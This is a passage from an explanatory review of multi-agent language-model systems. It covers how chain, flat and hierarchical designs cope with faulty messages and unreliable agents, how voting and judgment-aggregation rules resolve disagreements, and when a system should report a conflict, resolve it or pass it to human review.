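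These averages cover different mixes of tasks. Both hierarchies did all four tasks, but one of the two chains and one of the two flat teams did only programming, the task that suffered most. Judging by the published scores, programming makes up 40% of the average for chains and flat teams but 25% for hierarchies. The next table therefore compares the six systems on programming alone, using GPT-3.5 and inserted mistakes.

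| System | Huang and colleagues' label | Without mistakes | With mistakes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Chain | 50.0 | 26.8 | 23.2 |
| Self-collaboration | Chain | 76.2 | 40.9 | 35.3 |
| Camel | Flat | 62.2 | 29.3 | 32.9 |
| SPP | Flat | 65.2 | 34.8 | 30.4 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchy | 72.6 | 49.4 | 23.2 |
| MAD | Hierarchy | 62.2 | 53.7 | 8.5 |

The difference between chains and flat teams disappears, and AgentVerse loses exactly as much as MetaGPT, a chain. Only MAD, the 2023 debate system of Liang and colleagues, stands out. In MAD, two debaters address the same problem and a judge gives the final answer. Huang and colleagues made one debater unreliable, so the judge could still read the other's answer. They suggest that hierarchies do well because the agent at the top sees several versions of the answer.

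Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, found what looks like the opposite. They deliberately dropped, delayed, cut short or corrupted messages between agents in 100 tasks, including web administration, software repair and office work. The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. Across the 15,882 runs with a fault, the flat arrangement completed 53.0% of tasks, the chain 3.3% and the hierarchy 3.2%.

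### Tracing the evidence

"Flat" means something different in each study. In Camel, one of Huang and colleagues' flat teams, one agent writes and another gives it instructions and feedback. In Zhou and colleagues' chain, a planner directs a worker, a verifier checks the worker's evidence and a final agent decides. Their flat arrangement keeps these roles, but the worker also sends its evidence directly to the final agent.

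In the tested hierarchy, a supervisor gives the task to a single worker and then judges the evidence the worker sends back. If that message is lost, the supervisor has nothing to judge. The hierarchy's low score therefore has little to do with supervision, and the chain has the same problem.

The flat arrangement's advantage depends on where the fault strikes. The table gives its lead over the chain and the hierarchy in percentage points.

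| Fault | Direct route still carries good evidence | Lead of the flat arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the worker is lost | No | 0.5 or less |
| Result returning to the worker is lost | No | 0.7 or less |
| Result returning to the worker is corrupted | No | 0.3 or less |
| Worker's evidence is lost on its way to be checked | Yes | 66.5 to 66.6 |
| Worker's evidence is corrupted on its way to be checked | Yes | 41.3 to 42.3 |

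Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the worker's evidence on its way to be checked, which is where the extra route helps. The 53.0% figure reflects that choice of faults, and a different mix could have made the three arrangements look almost equal. Zhou and colleagues' definition of success also matters, because some tasks count as failures if the supporting evidence is missing, even when the final answer is right.

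A small model shows why a lost message is easier to survive than a corrupted one. Let *g* be the probability that a fault strikes before the two routes separate, and *f* the probability that it strikes each route afterwards, independently of the other. With one route, the system fails with probability *g* + (1 − *g*)*f*. With two routes and lost messages, it fails only if both are lost:

$$P_{\text{lost}} = g + (1-g)\,f^2$$

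If *g* is 5% and *f* is 10%, the second route reduces failures from 14.5% to about 6%. When a message is corrupted, the final agent receives two versions and has to choose between them. If it picks the right one with probability *s*,

$$P_{\text{corrupted}} = g + (1-g)\left[f^2 + 2f(1-f)(1-s)\right]$$

At *s* = ½ this is again 14.5%, so a second route helps against corruption only if the final agent chooses better than chance. That fits the smaller lead for corrupted evidence in the table. The same applies to contradictory inputs. If 104% arrives by one route and 140% by the other, the final agent needs a way to tell which figure came from the filing.

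A successful run can still contain an error that nobody corrected. In one of Zhou and colleagues' smaller tests, the flat arrangement completed every task despite the faults, but in 97.2% of the runs an agent along the way had accepted bad evidence. Those runs succeeded because the direct route bypassed the error. When part of a message was missing but the rest was readable, 76.2% of the resulting failures gave no immediate sign of trouble.

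### Access to the evidence

Independent access to the evidence explains these results better than the systems' labels do. The agent that decides needs a version of the evidence that the fault hasn't reached. MAD's judge has one in the other debater's answer, but the supervisor in Zhou and colleagues' hierarchy doesn't. Both systems count as hierarchies, but MAD did best in its study, while Zhou and colleagues' system did worst in theirs.

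In two tests, Zhou and colleagues changed access to the evidence but kept the structure the same. In the first, they corrupted evidence repeatedly, with 18 runs per condition. The flat arrangement succeeded in all 18 runs when its direct route was intact and in none when the corruption reached both routes.

The second comes from web administration tasks in the chain and the hierarchy. A message carrying a result was lost while the worker was still using its tools, and in 82 of 110 runs the system later received the data again. It succeeded in 74 of those 82 runs and failed in all 28 runs where the data never came back. Even without a second route, an agent could recover if it had another chance to look at the source.

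Huang and colleagues' evidence is less direct because their systems differ in many ways besides access. Huang and colleagues also compared two four-agent designs on 50 arithmetic questions with GPT-3.5. In one, a leader coordinated three workers, and in the other, all four agents exchanged answers with each other. When one agent became unreliable, the leader's team lost three or four correct answers, depending on the method, and the team of equals lost four or six. If having several versions of an answer were enough, the team of equals should have done at least as well as the leader's team, but a difference of one or two questions could easily be chance.

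They also found that a second version of the answer isn't always necessary. Changing the unreliable agent's instructions had cut the Self-collaboration chain's accuracy on programming from 76.2% to 43.3%. Accuracy recovered to 75.0% when they added an agent to inspect every message and told the others to challenge what they received. Banu's error-detection model similarly assumes that a supervisor catches some share of its workers' errors. An agent can often find a mistake in a program by reading the program, but it can't tell from the number alone that 140% should be 104%.

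Access to the evidence isn't always enough either. Every agent in Nilayam and colleagues' debates had the full question and could have checked the mathematics, yet the Llama models still abandoned correct answers. Mao and colleagues' arbiter may have had the documents and still sided with the majority. A system therefore also needs an agent that examines the evidence before seeing the others' answers.

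For Banco Norte, sending the liquidity specialist's report to the supervisor twice would only repeat the 140% figure. The supervisor needs the filing itself and should read it before the specialists' reports.

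## When should a system report a disagreement instead of settling it?

A supervisor that reads Banco Norte's filing first can reject the mistaken 140%. But if the question is ambiguous, conflicting answers may all be correct. Suppose the banking group has a liquidity ratio of 150% and its Spanish subsidiary has a ratio of 104%. Three agents each get a document about the group, and a fourth gets one about the subsidiary. When a user asks for "Banco Norte's" ratio, three agents correctly answer 150% and the fourth correctly answers 104%.

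A majority vote returns 150% and drops the other answer. In a debate, the agent with the subsidiary's document may withdraw its correct answer because three others disagree. An aggregator can list both ratios with the company each belongs to, but it can also average them to 127%, which is wrong for both companies.

Discussion can also lose facts that the answer depends on. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), agents reached the wrong final judgement after discussing 19.2% of the cases that a model could judge correctly with the full context. That figure may overstate the harm. The cases were chosen for a correct first answer, so accuracy could only fall, and a second call to a single model might also have got some wrong. The agents' majority view also tended to match the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly, so agreement after a debate may show only the model's initial leaning.

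### The discursive dilemma

A group can also contradict itself when every question has one right answer. Suppose a bank is "at risk" if its liquidity is short and its losses are rising, and not otherwise. Three analysts judge Banco Norte as follows.

| | Liquidity short? | Losses rising? | At risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Analyst 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Analyst 3 | No | Yes | No |
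| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A hierarchy whose supervisor takes the majority finding on each condition concludes that the bank is at risk. An ensemble that votes directly on the conclusion finds that it is not, even though both use the same opinions and each analyst is consistent.

The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described this problem in courts in 1986. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general version the discursive dilemma. With three conditions, the votes on the conditions can contradict even a unanimous conclusion. If each analyst rejects a different condition, all three conclude that the bank is safe, yet each condition passes by two votes to one.

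List and Pettit prove that changing the voting rule can't remove the problem. They consider rules that work for any consistent set of opinions each member might hold, and that treat all members alike and all propositions alike. No such rule can always decide every question without producing contradictory results or rejecting something that follows from what it has accepted.

The three analysts show why. Two of them accept "liquidity is short", two accept "losses are rising", and two accept "these are not both true", so a rule that treats all members alike and all propositions alike must accept all three statements or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. It also contradicts itself if it accepts none, because it has to decide every question. Rejecting "these are not both true" means accepting that both conditions hold, but the rule has declined to accept either one.

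A group therefore has to give something up. It can hope that discussion brings opinions closer together, as supporters of debate do. In the example, persuading Analyst 2 that losses are rising would be enough. It can give one member the final say, as a hierarchy does when the supervisor relies on its own judgement. It can decide the conditions first and derive the conclusion from them, whatever the members think of it. The remaining practical option is to leave some questions open.

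### Leaving a question open

One way to do this is to require more than a simple majority. If there are *k* propositions to settle, List and Pettit show that the accepted ones can't contradict each other if each has the support of more than

$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

of the group. The reason is that fewer than one member in *k* rejects any accepted proposition. Even if the members who reject different propositions are all different people, at least one member accepts everything on the list, and that member is consistent.

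The bank example has three propositions (the two conditions and the conclusion), so each needs more than two thirds of the votes, which is all three votes in a group of three or at least eight in a group of eleven. The three analysts above would settle none of them, and the system would have to report how they split on each one.

List and Pettit warn that a group bound by such a rule would usually be unable to act. This is a bigger problem for a system that has to approve or refuse a loan than for one that writes a risk assessment, which can describe an open question.

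A system can also leave only the disputed point open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives an example with four vaccine experts. Two say that vaccines A and B work. A third says that D works but A doesn't. The fourth says that A works and that C works if B does. These statements conflict only over whether A works. There are two ways to keep as many statements as possible without contradiction, and B, C and D work in both.

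The encyclopedia uses the example to criticise this method for ignoring that three experts support A and only one opposes it. A system that reports disagreements could avoid this by stating that B, C and D work and that the experts are split three to one in favour of A.

### Which verdict is more often right?

Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument* (2004), compare voting on conditions with voting on conclusions by how often each finds the truth. They assume that every voter judges each condition correctly with the same probability *p*, independently of the other voters and of the other condition. For three voters, a majority is right on one question with probability

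$$M(p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If the bank really is at risk, voting on conditions succeeds when the majority is right about both, which has probability *M*(*p*)². Voting on conclusions succeeds when at least two analysts are each right about both conditions, which has probability *M*(*p*²). The next table applies the model to analysts who are right 70% of the time and shows the percentage of cases in which each verdict is correct.

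| The bank's true state | Vote on each condition | Vote on conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so it is at risk | 61.5 | 48.5 |
| Only one condition holds | 83.1 | 88.6 |
| Neither condition holds | 95.3 | 97.7 |

Voting on conditions catches more at-risk banks than voting on conclusions, but it also wrongly flags more safe ones. If each condition holds for half of all banks, independently of the other, the two methods are about equally accurate overall, at 80.7% for conditions and 80.9% for conclusions. If each holds for only a fifth of banks, voting on conclusions is more accurate, at 92.8% compared with 90.1%, although it still misses more than half of the at-risk banks.

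Bovens and Rabinowicz find that voting on conditions is usually better than voting on the verdict when groups are larger and voters are more competent. It is also better at reaching the right verdict for the right reasons. If a bank is short of liquidity but its losses aren't rising, an analyst who believes the reverse will still correctly clear it. But that mistake would lead to the wrong remedies, which a risk report also has to list.

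The model also supports reporting cases where the two methods disagree. When each condition holds for half of all banks, the methods disagree on 6.6% of files, and 49% of the banks in those files are at risk, so either verdict is right only about half the time. When each condition holds for a fifth of banks, the methods disagree on 3.8% of files, and about 14% of those banks are at risk, compared with 4% of all banks. A system that asks each analyst about the conditions can count the votes both ways without another model call. Comparing the two results is a weaker check if the analysts' errors are correlated.

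Comparing the results of two ways of merging answers could also flag uncertain cases. On the harder questions in Sakai and colleagues' experiment, either the ordinary majority or their confidence-weighted rule, but not both, was right in 551 cases. The weighted rule was right in 366 of these, so always using it would still give the wrong answer in the other 185, about a third.

### When only one reply can go out

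Some systems can't show the user every view. *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) studies a tutor that has to send a student one reply at a time. Four agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 each propose a reply. The scaffolding agent breaks the task into steps, the misconception agent corrects errors, the motivation agent encourages the student, and the metacognition agent asks the student to explain their thinking. All four replies may be reasonable, so the disagreement is about priorities.

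The agents review one another's proposals without knowing who wrote them, and take a trial vote. They then revise their proposals and vote again. If the second vote is tied, they hold another round on the tied proposals, and a fixed order of roles settles any remaining tie.

Qiu and Gill tested four voting rules. Depending on the rule, agents picked one of four proposals (plurality), ranked all four, divided 25 points among them (cumulative voting), or approved as many as they liked. Claude Haiku 4.5 played students with six different profiles, working on science questions and programming tasks. The table shows how often the leader of the trial vote lost the final vote, how often a tie needed special handling, and how many times each role won.

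| Voting rule | Leader lost | Tie handling | Scaffolding | Misconception | Motivation | Metacognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.70 | 0.10 | 61 | 42 | 30 | 89 |
| Ranked | 0.59 | 0.05 | 77 | 70 | 33 | 43 |
| Cumulative | 0.56 | 0.03 | 54 | 42 | 27 | 113 |
| Approval | 0.64 | 0.14 | 69 | 56 | 39 | 70 |

The voting rule seems to strongly affect which agent wins. The metacognition agent won 48% of the time with cumulative voting and 19% with ranked voting. Ties were too rare under either rule to explain the difference.

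The effect of deliberation is harder to judge. Trial-vote leaders lost the final vote at rates from 0.56 to 0.70, which Qiu and Gill take as evidence that deliberation changes the outcome. But with four proposals, many leaders would lose even if the two votes were unrelated. If trial-vote leaders were spread across roles much as the winners under plurality were, chance alone would produce a rate of about 0.71, almost the same as the observed 0.70. The other three rates are below what chance would produce, so under those rules the trial vote helped predict the winner. The study doesn't include a second vote on unrevised proposals, which would show how much the revisions mattered.

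Small leads probably explain many of the changes in winner. In one lesson about the words "altitude" and "elevation", the misconception agent led the trial vote with 34 points out of 100, and the metacognition agent had 31. After the revisions, the metacognition agent won 35 to 25. Their scores had changed by only 13 points combined. A report that named only the winner would not show how divided the agents were.

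No single rule was best for the students. Approval voting gave the largest gain on the science questions but the smallest increase in working programs. On the programs, a single tutor did almost as well as the best voting rule. Qiu and Gill say these results are too limited to confirm any difference. They recommend recording a tutor's proposals, votes and any use of the fixed order, so that a teacher can see the disagreement even though the student gets one reply.

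### Matching the response to the conflict

A system also shouldn't report every disagreement. A user who asks for a current figure doesn't need to know that older sources give a different one. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that tests whether a model responds appropriately to each kind of conflict. It has 458 questions, with an average of 9.2 Google search results each. Two annotators labelled every question independently and discussed any differences, and a third reviewed the result.

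For the question "When did Toyota first come?", the search snippets gave dates such as 1933, 1937 and 1955, which seemed to contradict one another. Only the full articles showed that the dates referred to different events in the company's history.

The table shows the expected response for each label and the percentage of appropriate responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode. The fifth column gives results when the model predicts the kind of conflict before it answers, and the last column gives results when the prompt includes the annotators' label.

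| Kind of conflict | Expected response | Questions | Plain prompt | Predicts the kind first | Given the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | One direct answer without hedging | 161 | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Several compatible answers | All of them, without presenting a debate | 115 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated or false source | The current, correct answer | 67 | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | A neutral summary of each side | 115 | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

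The last row covers questions on which experts disagree and no source settles the matter, such as whether fasting helps people with diabetes. Banco Norte's file contains no conflict of this kind. The disagreement is part of the answer to such questions, but the plain prompt usually failed to convey it.

On questions with one correct answer, the plain-prompt responses included it 90.8% of the time, but only 68.3% of all responses were appropriate, so finding the right answer wasn't the main difficulty. When asked when season 5 of *Prison Break* came out, one model correctly answered April 4, 2017, but added that the season "was released" on May 30. Another source gives May 30 as the date of the last episode. The model combined a mistaken source with a correct one, and an aggregator can produce the same kind of false compromise.

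Predicting the kind of conflict before answering raised the overall score from 68.3% to 76.6%, or about 38 more appropriate responses. Questions with conflicting opinions got about 43 more, while questions without a conflict got six fewer. A system that looks for disagreements will sometimes report one that isn't there. The predictions are also unreliable, since even the best model tested on this task, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the kind of conflict correctly only 65.3% of the time.

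The results in the last column suggest that models can respond well when told the kind of conflict. These scores are somewhat inflated, because the label also indicates which response will score well. The scorer was itself a Gemini model, although it agreed with human judgements on 89 of 100 examples. The benchmark is also a limited test of how models handle misinformation, since only five questions involve a false source. All the models date from 2024 or 2025. None was tested in a team, so the study doesn't show whether debate or a supervisor would improve the predictions.

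Detecting a conflict is easier than identifying its cause. In *ConflictRAG* (2026), about 68% of questions from AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, had more than one detected conflict. A rule that sent every conflict to a person would therefore send most of these questions, though many of the conflicting answers may be valid. One of the paper's baselines instead finds pairs of contradictory passages and answers from a consistent subset, which could discard a correct reading along with the false ones.

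### Omitting a valid answer or including a false one

Cattan and colleagues examined 40 inappropriate responses from their best model and found two opposite errors. When there were several compatible answers, the model most often gave only one. When there was no conflict or a source was outdated, it often hedged or listed alternatives the user didn't need. Telling a model to include more answers would reduce the first error but increase the second.

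The right balance depends on the cost of each error. Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being valid, leaving out a valid answer costs $c_o$, and including a false one costs $c_f$. Including the answer has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_o}$$

If including a false answer is as bad as omitting a valid one, the system should include any answer that is more likely valid than not. If including a false answer is three times as bad, the system should include only answers with a more than 75% probability of being valid.

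Passing the case to a person is a third option. If review costs $c_h$ and the reviewer always gets the answer right, review is cheapest when

$$\frac{c_h}{c_o} < p < 1 - \frac{c_h}{c_f}$$

Suppose the penalty is 1 for omitting a correct answer, 3 for including a false one and 0.5 for asking a person to review it. The system should then omit answers that are less than 50% likely to be correct, include those that are more than 83% likely and send the rest to a person. If the penalty for a review is above 0.75, review is never worthwhile. Reviewers also make mistakes, which narrows the range of probabilities where review is worthwhile.

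The system would also need reliable probabilities, which neither vote shares nor a model's confidence can be trusted to provide. Ng and colleagues' argument scores have a similar limitation, because a single cut-off at 0.5 gives scores of 0.49 and 0.02 the same verdict. A developer could send mid-range scores to human review, but would first have to check how often claims with each score are true.

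Asking the user often takes less work than a review, but it only resolves some conflicts. If "Banco Norte" could mean the group or the subsidiary, the user probably knows which one they meant. But the user is unlikely to know whether the filing's 104% or the blog's 64% is correct, so that conflict needs a check of the sources or an expert. The system also doesn't need to ask if both companies have the same rating, or if the answer can give both ratios in one sentence.

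Cattan and colleagues chose a combined answer over a clarifying question because they wanted one approach for all kinds of conflict. They also removed 18 questions for which the search found no relevant sources, where declining to answer might have been the best response. Their benchmark therefore can't show when a system should ask, decline or pass a case to a reviewer. A test of those choices would have to penalize a system for the time it takes from users and reviewers, because otherwise the system could avoid every error by never answering.
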